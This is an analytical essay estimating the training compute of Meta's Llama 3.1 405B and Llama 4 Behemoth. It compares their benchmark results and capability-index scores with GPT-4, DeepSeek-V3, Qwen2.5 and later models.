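Meta avoided a common weakness by varying the ratio of tokens to parameters at every compute budget. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns against fitting a law to models that all have the same ratio, because laws that fit such data equally well can disagree sharply about any other ratio. But Meta published its results as a chart without a table of losses, so outsiders had to recover the points from the image. Researchers often leave out details that others would need to reproduce their work, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws.

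No one has tested Meta's choice of size directly, which would require a second run of 3.8×10^25 FLOP with a different model size. DeepMind could make this comparison for Chinchilla because it had already trained Gopher, a larger model, with about the same compute.

### Why the exact size mattered little

Meta noticed that its loss curves became flatter around the minimum as the compute budget grew, and concluded that small changes in the split between parameters and training tokens would hardly affect the final model. So it was comfortable with 405 billion parameters instead of 402 billion.

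The loss formula predicts this flattening. Only its terms for model size and data depend on how compute is split between the two, and both terms shrink as compute grows. With Epoch AI's constants, their sum at Meta's full budget is less than a quarter of its value at 10^22 FLOP, so the same proportional departure from the best split raises the loss less than a quarter as much. The formula gives a loss of 1.8926 for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and 1.8917 for the best split, which has 619 billion parameters. A model a third smaller than the predicted optimum therefore has a predicted loss only 0.05% higher.

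The mistake looks larger when measured in compute, because at this scale even a tiny reduction in loss takes a lot of extra training. By the formula, the same relative error in model size wastes the same share of the budget at any scale. Czech and colleagues estimate that Meta could have reached the same loss with 6.5% fewer operations by using a better split.

They value that at $1.4 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming 50% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate is probably too low. Their assumptions give about $2.8 million at the H100's BF16 peak rate, so they appear to have used a rate twice as high. Meta's own figure for the GPU-hours is 30.84 million, and 6.5% of that is about 2 million, or $4 million at the same price.

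Even if Meta did choose too small a model, one with 405 billion parameters needs about a third less compute to generate each token than one with 620 billion. Meta's scaling law covered only training, but for a model that many people will run, this saving could easily exceed 6.5% of the training compute.

### The forecast on ARC Challenge

Before committing the compute, Meta also wanted to predict how well the model would perform on tasks. A loss forecast isn't enough for this, since a small improvement in predicting text may correspond to a large gain on one test and none on another. Accuracy is also hard to extrapolate from small models, because weak models score close to chance on multiple-choice tests and may keep doing so while their knowledge slowly improves.

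*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* avoids this problem with a two-step forecast. The first step uses training compute to predict log-likelihood, a measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This can improve steadily even while the model still picks the wrong option. Meta fitted a straight line relating training compute to the negative log-likelihood per character, which falls as the model improves. It used only the compute-optimal small models to fit the line, then extended the line to the full compute budget.

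In the second step, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve relating log-likelihood to accuracy. The curve starts near chance, rises steeply and levels off near a perfect score. Meta couldn't tell from the small models where the curve levels off, so it added the Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute. To make a forecast, Meta read the expected log-likelihood off the line from the first step and used the curve to convert it to accuracy.

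Meta published the result for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The forecast slightly underestimated the 405B's accuracy. Meta called the method "quite accurate" over an extrapolation of four orders of magnitude, though the 405B used 3,800 times as much training compute as the largest model behind the forecast, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude more.

This is a success for the first step, but ARC Challenge was an easy test of the method as a whole. The post-trained 405B scored 96.9% on it, and the post-trained 70B scored 94.8% with about a sixth of the compute. A guess that the 405B would match the 70B would have been only about two points too low. The forecast probably concerned the pre-trained 405B, but near the top of any S-shaped curve, even a substantial error in log-likelihood changes the predicted accuracy very little. A benchmark in the steep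 part of the curve, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which the 405B scored 51.1%, would have been a harder test, but Meta published no forecast for GPQA.

Later research gives mixed reasons to expect the method to work elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from pre-training loss. Performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. Meta's method uses the log-likelihood of the benchmark's own answers and allows for a curve, so its failure rate can't be inferred from that figure. But the sensitivity to small changes makes Meta's second step look less reliable, because the Llama 2 models that helped fix the curve had different training data and a different tokenizer.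 Measuring log-likelihood per character reduces the tokenizer problem but doesn't address the difference in data.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute, and it models the relationship without an intermediate step. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) helps reconcile the two findings. It reports that simple laws for accuracy often hold under controlled conditions, while forecasts for tasks in general are much noisier than forecasts of loss. Meta's small models shared one data mix and one training procedure, so the first step of its forecast was close to those conditions. Post-training falls outside them because it can change benchmark scores considerably without any change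 in pre-training compute.

So the ARC result is good evidence that a careful developer can forecast one benchmark for its own next model, but weak evidence that Meta could have forecast most benchmarks. Meta didn't rely on forecasts alone when it used a similar method to choose its data mix. It used small models to predict how a large model trained on each candidate mix would perform, then trained a larger model on the chosen mix and checked its benchmark results.

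### Why Meta chose a dense model

Meta said it chose a dense design to "maximize training stability", and presented the choice as part of a general policy of keeping development simple enough to scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router has to learn which experts should handle each token while the experts themselves are still changing. If it sends too many tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the hardware that holds them sits idle. A dense model has no router and therefore fewer ways to fail, which Meta preferred for a run that would occupy up to 16,384 GPUs for months.

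Meta also expected little from changes to the architecture, and the 405B's design differs only slightly from Llama 2's. One change lets groups of attention heads share some of their stored values, which saves memory and speeds up text generation. Meta attributes the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better, more varied data and larger-scale training.

The dense design made the choice of size simpler as well, because Meta had to divide its compute only between parameters and training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, it would also have had to choose how many experts to build and how many to use for each token, and those choices could change the best number of training tokens.

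The 405B's pre-training was stable. But Meta reports no mixture-of-experts run at the same scale, so we can't tell how much of that stability came from the dense design, or how much quality Meta gave up by choosing it.

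## What did the extra compute buy in capability?

Meta used about six times as much compute for the 405B as for the 70B, and the larger model scored 2 to 9 points higher on six widely used benchmarks. On five of the six, the gap between the 8B and the 70B was more than twice as large. By the end of 2024, models trained with between a sixth and a twelfth of the 405B's compute had matched it on many tests.

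### The Llama 3.1 family

Meta trained the 8B and the 70B on about 15 trillion tokens each, so the formula gives

8B: 6 × (8×10^9) × (15×10^12) ≈ 7.2×10^23 FLOP

70B: 6 × (70×10^9) × (15×10^12) ≈ 6.3×10^24 FLOP

Training compute grows 8.75-fold from the 8B to the 70B and sixfold from the 70B to the 405B's 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists higher figures for the two smaller models, 1.2×10^24 and 7.9×10^24. Each matches the geometric mean of the formula's result and an estimate from Meta's GPU-hours at 40% utilization, so Epoch AI probably averaged the two. The formula's figures are better for comparing the three models because they all come from the same method.

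*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these scores, in percent, for the post-trained models:

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B | Gain, 8B to 70B | Gain, 70B to 405B | 405B's remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 84.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 73.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 72.6 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
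| MATH (competition problems) | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 26.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 48.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 18.1 | 6.9 | 26.7 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 32.8 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 13.9 | 4.4 | 48.9 |

The 70B already solved 95% of the problems in GSM8K, so more compute could have added at most five points. ARC Challenge, the test in Meta's forecast, was also near its ceiling. When scores are this high, the share of errors removed is a fairer measure than points gained. By that measure, the 405B did well on GSM8K, making 35% fewer errors than the 70B. It made 44% fewer on HumanEval, about 20% fewer on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH, and only 8% fewer on GPQA.

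MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA are more informative about returns to compute, because all three models had room to improve on them. The 405B's gains over the 70B were a little over a third of the 70B's gains over the 8B. The smaller increase in compute explains only some of the difference. Per tenfold increase in compute, the gain fell from 19 points to 9 on MMLU-Pro, from 17 to 7 on MATH and from 15 to 6 on GPQA.

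HumanEval is the exception, but it has only 164 problems, and the 405B's lead of 8.5 points amounts to 14 of them. GPQA is also small, and its Diamond subset has only 198 questions. On that subset, Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, the model card for a later release, reports 48.0% for the 70B and 49.0% for the 405B, a difference of two questions. So six times the compute made no detectable difference on the hardest science questions in the set.

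### Why the family is not a clean experiment

Meta used similar recipes for the three models, which makes them easier to compare than models from different companies. But the number of training tokens barely changed, so nearly all the extra compute went into more parameters. The scores therefore show what a larger model gains from roughly the same amount of text. A developer with six times the compute would normally also train on more text.

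The smaller models were also far from compute-optimal. The 8B had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter and the 70B about 210, compared with 39 for the 405B. Meta overtrained them on purpose so that they would take less compute to run. As a result, the 8B and 70B are weaker than the best models Meta could have trained with the same compute, which makes the 405B look better by comparison.

The loss formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. With Epoch AI's refitted constants for the Chinchilla experiments, the predicted losses are 2.022 for the 8B, 1.930 for the 70B and 1.893 for the 405B. A compute-optimal model could match the 8B's loss with about 5.5 times less compute than Meta used, and the 70B's with 1.7 times less. Measured in compute-optimal training, the gap between the 8B and 70B therefore grows from 8.75-fold to 28-fold, and the gap between the 70B and 405B from sixfold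 to almost tenfold.

By the same formula, the drop in loss from the 70B to the 405B is 41% of the drop from the 8B to the 70B. On MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, the later gain is 32 to 38% of the earlier one. The shrinking gains on hard tests are therefore close to what a smooth scaling law would predict, and a sudden limit to what scale can achieve isn't needed to explain them. This is only suggestive, because the constants come from DeepMind's text and models, and the 8B's ratio of 1,900 tokens per parameter requires extrapolating the formula a long way.

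Post-training biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Meta used the 405B to improve the 8B and the 70B during post-training, so both benefited from compute that their own totals leave out. Without this help, the gap between them and the 405B would probably have been wider. Meta doesn't report how much the help improved the smaller models, so outsiders can't correct for it.

Targeted data can also substitute for scale on a narrow test. In an experiment, Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the annealing stage. The 8B model's results on those tests improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B's barely changed. Meta left benchmark training sets out of the annealing data for its released models, but other developers may have included them, and a small model's score on one test is a poor guide to its general ability.

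### The 405B and GPT-4

Meta also compared the 405B with a model it labels "GPT-4 (0125)". The 405B scored higher on 14 of 16 tests, tied on one and scored lower on one. Its largest leads were on hard tests, including MMLU-Pro (73.3% to 64.8%) and GPQA (51.1% to 41.4%).

These leads don't show the effect of the 405B having 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute, because the model labeled GPT-4 in Meta's comparison is a later one. Epoch AI lists that January 2024 version as a preview of GPT-4 Turbo and gives its training compute as unknown. The estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP is for the original GPT-4 of 2023, which Meta's comparison leaves out.

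The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does cover the original. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines nearly 40 benchmarks using a statistical model similar to those that exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. The relationship between a model's capability and its score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

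where s sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. A model rates highly if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models can therefore be comparable even if nobody gave them the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. As Epoch AI points out, an ECI value is an abstract number on its own. For orientation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in mid-2024, is at exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at exactly 150.

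| Model | Release | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 (estimate) | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7.2×10^23 | 115.1 | 105.5–121.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6.3×10^24 | 125.4 | 122.7–129.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 129.0 | 126.6–132.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8×10^24 | 129.1 | 123.8–133.4 |
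| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 6.3×10^24 | 127.5 | 125.2–131.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133.0 | 129.4–139.0 |

The 405B scores 3.2 points higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but that version's uncertainty range contains the 405B's entire range. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.7. The gap between the two GPT-4 versions is larger than the gap between the March version and the 405B, even though Epoch AI assigns both GPT-4 versions the same training compute. Scores also change slightly between editions of the index. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the 405B 128 points, one fewer than the table above.

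The 405B was probably somewhat more capable than the original GPT-4, but the index can't show how much of that came from compute. Going from Llama's 70B to the 405B added 3.6 points, or 4.6 per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, using 1.8 times GPT-4's compute would add only about one point. Sixteen months of progress in data and post-training could easily account for the other two points, and so could measurement error. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2 one day after the 405B. Epoch AI estimates that it took about the same compute as GPT-4, and its score of 127.5 is between those of GPT-4 and the 405B.

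By July 2024 the original GPT-4 was no longer the leading model. In Meta's results, the 405B trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o by 2.5 points on GPQA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8.3, though it was ahead of Claude on MATH. On the ECI, GPT-4o had 128.8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0. Meta's description of the 405B as close to the state of the art was fair. Its compute had brought it level with the leading models, but not clearly ahead of any of them.

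### Llama 3.3 70B

In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, which came close to the 405B with a sixth of its pre-training compute. Meta published these scores:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
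| MBPP EvalPlus (short programs) | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| MGSM (word problems in several languages) | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| BFCL v2 (using software tools) | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Llama 3.3 beat the 405B on three of the nine tests, convincingly on MATH and IFEval but by only three questions on GPQA Diamond. It was at most a point behind on HumanEval, MBPP and MGSM. It remained clearly weaker on tool use and on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which depend heavily on knowledge. Its MMLU score was the same as its predecessor's.

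That pattern makes sense if Meta changed only the post-training. Meta probably reused the pre-trained model from Llama 3.1 70B. The card doesn't confirm this, but it lists the same 7.0 million GPU-hours, about the same 15 trillion tokens, and the same December 2023 knowledge cutoff. Post-training can teach a model to work through a problem more carefully or follow instructions more exactly, but it uses much less text than pre-training, so it has far less opportunity to add facts.

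Epoch AI rates the first version of Meta's 70B model, from April 2024, at 122.5 points, the July version at 125.4 and the third, Llama 3.3, at 127.5. This five-point rise over eight months took little or no extra pre-training compute, yet it is larger than the 3.6-point gap between the July version and the 405B. Some of the rise may still have depended on the 405B, which Meta used to improve the July version. Meta's fine-tuning data for Llama 3.3 also included more than 25 million synthetic examples, but Meta doesn't name the model that generated them. If it was the 405B, part of Llama 3.3's quality came from a training run that isn't counted in its compute total.

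The results don't imply that a 70B model can replace a 405B model in general, because Meta never released a 405B model with Llama 3.3's post-training. That post-training would presumably have raised the larger model's scores too, and might have restored most of its lead.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in the same month. It is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

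6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

This is less than an eleventh of the 405B's total. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Dividing the operations by the GPU-hours gives an average of 343 TFLOP/s per GPU, compared with 342 for the 405B. DeepSeek trained in FP8, which doubles the theoretical peak, but its chips did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as Meta's. It needed far fewer GPU-hours because its model needed far fewer operations.

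DeepSeek tested the pre-trained versions of several models in its own evaluation framework, with the same settings for each. This comparison is especially useful because it leaves out post-training. It also includes Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, text prediction (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.638 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
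| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 71.9 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| MMLU | 85.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.3 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 54.4 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.2 |

The 405B's scores are much lower in this table than in Meta's results (49.0% instead of 73.8% on MATH, for example) because these are pre-trained models and DeepSeek prompted them differently. Only comparisons within the table are meaningful. Excluding text prediction, DeepSeek-V3 was ahead of the 405B on 20 of 31 benchmarks and behind on 5. On the other 6, they were within 0.3 points of each other, which DeepSeek treats as a tie. DeepSeek-V3's leads were largest in mathematics, code and Chinese, and the 405B was clearly better at reading comprehension.

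The 405B also remained about 1% better than DeepSeek-V3 at predicting text, the task that pre-training optimizes directly and that scaling laws describe. DeepSeek-V3 came that close with a twelfth of the compute, which is a large gain in efficiency that training data resembling the benchmarks can't fully explain. Better data for mathematics and code probably explains much of DeepSeek-V3's lead on tests of those subjects, since it scored almost 13 points higher on MATH despite being no better at predicting text overall.

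Qwen2.5-72B shows the same split more sharply. It beat the 405B on MATH and MMLU-Pro with a fifth of the compute, but it was 18% worse at predicting text and nearly 11 points worse at recalling facts. The post-trained versions of the two models are level on the ECI. The 405B's compute therefore seems to have given it broad knowledge and a better general model of text, which exam-style benchmarks measure only in part. DeepSeek-V3 matched the 405B's factual recall, perhaps because it has even more parameters to store facts in, although it uses only a small fraction of them at a time.

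After post-training, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and 59.1% on GPQA. Meta reports 88.6%, 73.3% and 51.1% for the 405B. DeepSeek's training total also leaves out the compute used to develop DeepSeek-R1, a separate model that works through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek used examples from R1 to teach V3 to reason, but counts only 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training. The well-known $5.6 million cost of V3 assumes $2 per GPU-hour and excludes earlier research and experiments.

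### More compute or a better method

A developer can improve a model by using more compute with the same method, which gives returns to scale, or by finding a method that gets more from the same compute, which is a gain in efficiency. Comparing models within the Llama 3.1 family mostly shows returns to scale, though overtraining and shared post-training distort the comparison. Comparing the successive 70B models mostly shows gains in efficiency, because their pre-training compute hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a much more efficient method existed by the end of 2024, but it can't show which change mattered most, because it differs from the 405B in architecture, data, number format and post-training.

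A developer that has found a better method can still gain by using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with 3.8×10^26 FLOP, ten times the 405B's total, and its ECI of 137.6 is 8.6 points higher. Some of that difference must come from improvements in methods during the seven months between the two releases. DeepSeek built R1 from the same pre-trained model as DeepSeek-V3, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and R1 scores 6.7 points higher than V3 with an estimated 6% more training compute. R1 also writes much longer answers, so some of its gain comes from extra compute each time someone uses it, which training totals don't include.

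Benchmarks can also exaggerate efficiency gains. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024, has an ECI of 131.0, two points above the 405B, though it was trained with about a fortieth of the compute. Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic text, much of it resembling textbooks and exercises. That kind of data may help more on tests than in ordinary use, and ECI can't show whether it does because it is calculated from benchmark scores.

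Newer models now score well above all of these. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's table, which runs to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.3 points, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 161.0. The 405B is 32 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap ten times its lead over the original GPT-4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 149.7, almost 21 points more than the 405B, with an estimated 9.7×10^24 FLOP of training compute, about a quarter of what the 405B used.

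## How large was the Behemoth run, and how large was it meant to be?

Behemoth's pre-training probably took between 4×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The usual estimate of 5.2×10^25 uses the only dataset size Meta published, and is more likely too low than too high. Even the top of the range is far below Meta's plan. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected Llama 4 to need almost ten times as much compute as Llama 3, which would be nearly 4×10^26 FLOP.

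### What Meta stated

When it previewed Behemoth in April 2025, Meta gave these figures:

| Item | Meta's figure |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 288 billion |
| Total parameters | nearly two trillion |
| Experts | 16 |
| Number format | FP8 |
| GPUs | 32K |
| Computing rate | 390 TFLOP/s per GPU |
| "Overall data mixture" | more than 30 trillion tokens |

Meta did not state Behemoth's total compute or the number of tokens it trained on. The 30 trillion figure may describe the stock of text, images and video behind all the Llama 4 models, since Meta compares it with the whole Llama 3 mixture. Readers usually take it as Behemoth's token count because it comes straight after the sentence about Behemoth's GPUs. If it does describe the shared stock, Behemoth could have trained on only part of it, or on some of it more than once.

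Meta didn't name the GPUs either. They were almost certainly H100s, which Meta used for Scout and Maverick and was buying in very large numbers.

The parameter counts give a rough picture of the design. Suppose Behemoth sends each token to one of its 16 experts. Let S be the parameters that every token uses and E the parameters in one expert, added up over all layers. Then

S + E = 288 billion

S + 16E ≈ 2,000 billion

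which gives about 114 billion for E and 174 billion for S. On that assumption, 60% of the parameters active for a token are the same for every token, and the router chooses only the other 40%.

### The usual estimate

With 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives

6 × (288×10^9) × (30×10^12) ≈ 5.2×10^25 FLOP

This is 1.36 times the 405B's total, and it matches Epoch AI's preliminary estimate.

The GPU figures can't confirm this total, because Meta didn't say how long the run lasted. They do show how long it should have taken. If 32K means 32,768 GPUs, the time is

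(5.2×10^25) / (32,768 × 390×10^12) ≈ 4.1×10^6 seconds

or about 47 days. The 405B took at least 78 days on half as many GPUs. In GPU-hours the two runs are closer, with about 37 million for Behemoth and 30.84 million for the 405B.

Behemoth's 390 TFLOP/s per GPU is only 20% of an H100's FP8 peak, or 39% of its BF16 peak, although Meta says it achieved high utilization. The 405B run was slightly faster, at 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, even though Meta had since moved to the faster FP8 format.

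The mixture-of-experts design is a likely reason. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) explain in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that developers often spread a model's experts over many servers. Tokens then have to cross the slower network between servers, leaving GPUs idle. FP8 may still have helped, since the model might have run even more slowly in BF16.

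### The compute of Scout and Maverick

Meta was more forthcoming about the two models it released. In their model card, Meta gives token counts and GPU-hours, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | FLOP | Average TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 4.1×10^24 | 227 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.38 million | 2.2×10^24 | 262 |

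Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total and Scout has 109 billion, but Scout took almost twice as much compute because it trained on almost twice as many tokens. Training both took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B alone.

These totals leave out most of the teacher model's work. Behemoth needs a forward pass of 2 × 288 billion operations to produce its probabilities for one token, while training Maverick on that token takes 6 × 17 billion. If Meta had run a finished Behemoth over all of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens, the forward passes would have taken 1.3×10^25 FLOP, nearly six times as much as Maverick's own training.

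Meta avoided most of this by training the two models together, which it calls codistillation. Behemoth needed a forward pass on each token for its own training anyway, and Meta used the resulting probabilities as targets for Maverick. Meta ran separate passes through Behemoth only for data it later added to Maverick's training.

### How many tokens did Behemoth train on?

Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, so the size of the data mixture clearly didn't fix the number for each model. Behemoth's could have been lower or higher than 30 trillion:

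| Tokens | Basis | FLOP | Multiple of the 405B | Days at the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion | Same as Maverick | 3.8×10^25 | 1.0 | 34 |
| 30 trillion | Stated minimum for the mixture | 5.2×10^25 | 1.4 | 47 |
| 40 trillion | Same as Scout | 6.9×10^25 | 1.8 | 63 |
| 45 trillion | Three times Llama 3's data | 7.8×10^25 | 2.0 | 70 |
| 60 trillion | Four times Llama 3's data | 1.0×10^26 | 2.7 | 94 |

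Codistillation gives a lower bound on Behemoth's training data. Meta says Behemoth's training passes supplied the targets for most of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens, so Behemoth must have trained on more than half that number. If the two models trained on the same data in parallel from start to finish, 22 trillion would be the natural estimate for both. But a developer has little reason to stop its largest model that early when it has more data available and is already training a small model on 40 trillion tokens.

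The two highest figures in the table come from Patel and colleagues, who believe that Behemoth required far more data than the 15 trillion tokens used for the 405B. They call the amount "3-4x order of magnitude larger", which presumably means three to four times, since three orders of magnitude would be 15 quadrillion tokens and would have taken 64 years to train on with Meta's 32,768 GPUs. They don't say where the number comes from, and "required" might mean the data the model needed rather than the data it was trained on.

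Meta's reliability data are a better check. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a Meta paper, includes data from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs but doesn't name the model. It does describe an error that corrupted 32 consecutive parameters in a single expert of that model, which had two trillion parameters in total. That size fits Behemoth and none of the models Meta released in the Llama series.

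The paper's breakdown by cause adds up to 678 unexpected interruptions, at an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs per server, 32,768 GPUs make 4,096 servers, which would have about 9.4 interruptions a day and reach 678 in 72 days. If the GPUs ran at 390 TFLOP/s for 96% of that time, they performed 7.6×10^25 FLOP, enough to train on 44 trillion tokens.

That is close to three times Llama 3's data, but the agreement could be a coincidence. A "recurring" job may include several attempts, or stretches that Meta later discarded and repeated. The GPUs would also have processed fewer tokens per day during any training on very long texts. Still, 72 days is 50% longer than the usual estimate implies, and its source is independent of the 30 trillion figure. Since Meta also described its mixture as "more than" 30 trillion tokens, 5.2×10^25 looks like a conservative estimate. A total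 around 7×10^25 would fit the evidence at least as well.

### Did sparsity make Behemoth's compute worth more?

A comparison in FLOP may understate the scale of a mixture-of-experts model like Behemoth. When Meta previewed it, some outsiders argued that it had about four times the effective compute of the 405B. Effective compute here is the compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss.

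The argument is based on Behemoth's sparsity: the model uses roughly one parameter in seven or eight for each token. Measurements on other mixture-of-experts models suggest that, at this level of sparsity, one operation does as much as about three in a dense model. Behemoth's training compute was about 1.36 times that of Llama 3.1 405B, so its run would be equivalent to a dense run about 4 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's.

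We can use the same reasoning to estimate how much data Behemoth should have had. A sparse model has more parameters to train than its active count suggests, so its best ratio of tokens to active parameters is also about three times higher. Meta used 39 tokens per parameter for the 405B. Tripling that to 117 gives 34 trillion tokens for Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters, which is close to Meta's mixture of more than 30 trillion. On this view, Behemoth was a flagship that had the right amount of data for its size, not a medium-sized model that Meta gave the name to after a larger run failed.

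Other results make a factor of three believable. DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, predicted text almost as well as the 405B with a twelfth of the compute, although better data and methods also contributed. Maverick was trained with about a seventeenth of the 405B's compute. In Meta's model card, the pre-trained version of Maverick is level with the pre-trained 405B on MMLU (85.5% to 85.2%), well ahead on MATH (61.2% to 53.5%), and slightly behind on questions in several languages. Distillation from Behemoth must account for part of Maverick's performance.

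But nobody has measured the factor of three for Behemoth, and it may not apply well to that model. If each token goes to one expert, 174 billion of the 288 billion active parameters behave like a dense model, so measurements on models made up almost entirely of experts may overstate the gain. The token calculation also assumes that 39 tokens per parameter is the right ratio for a dense model. Czech and colleagues refit Meta's own experiments and got a ratio nearer 16. Tripling that gives 48 tokens per parameter, or 14 trillion tokens for Behemoth, in which case it had at least twice as much data as it needed.

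The argument also assumes that Meta executed the run well. Patel and colleagues report that Meta changed its routing method partway through and that this reduced the model's quality somewhat. Four times the 405B is therefore a fair guess at what the design could deliver, but a weak guide to what Meta got. The gain from the design also gives Meta no advantage over competitors that train mixture-of-experts models.

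### What Meta had planned

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), a week after the 405B's release, Zuckerberg told investors that the compute for Llama 4 "will likely be almost 10x more" than for Llama 3, and that later models would need more still. He said Meta was aiming for the most advanced model in the industry in 2025, and that he would rather build capacity too early than too late.

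Three months later, Meta had the hardware for it. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (October 30, 2024), Zuckerberg said the company was training "the Llama 4 models" on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s", larger than any he had seen reported elsewhere. He expected the smaller models to be ready first, early in 2025.

His two statements fit together. If 100,000 H100s ran at 400 TFLOP/s for 90 days, they would perform

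100,000 × (400×10^12) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

or 8.2 times the 405B's total. With a slightly higher rate or a slightly longer run, the total would be "almost 10x". Such a run was also within reach of the industry at the time. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s.

Behemoth could not have reached that size on the hardware Meta disclosed. At 390 TFLOP/s each, 32,768 GPUs would need 344 days to reach ten times the 405B's compute, but only 157 days passed between the October call and the April preview. Even if Behemoth had trained for all 157 days with 96% effective training time, it would have used 1.7×10^26 FLOP, 4.4 times as much as the 405B.

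### Could "Llama 4" have meant something else?

Zuckerberg may have been talking about a generation of models rather than a single run. He said "models" in October, but some of the coverage mentioned only one. Sherwood News' *Zuckerberg*, for example, describes the cluster as training "the company's next AI model, Llama 4". A cluster of 100,000 GPUs can run three jobs of 32,000 at once, so his October statement could be accurate even if no single run used more than 32,000.

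The July forecast is still wrong on that reading. By the usual estimate, Behemoth, Scout and Maverick together took 5.8×10^25 FLOP. The three Llama 3.1 models took 4.5×10^25, so compute for the family grew by about 30%. GPU-hours grew even less, from 39.3 million to roughly 46 million, and the second figure includes some downtime for Behemoth. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs supplies 216 million GPU-hours in 90 days, almost five times the Llama 4 total.

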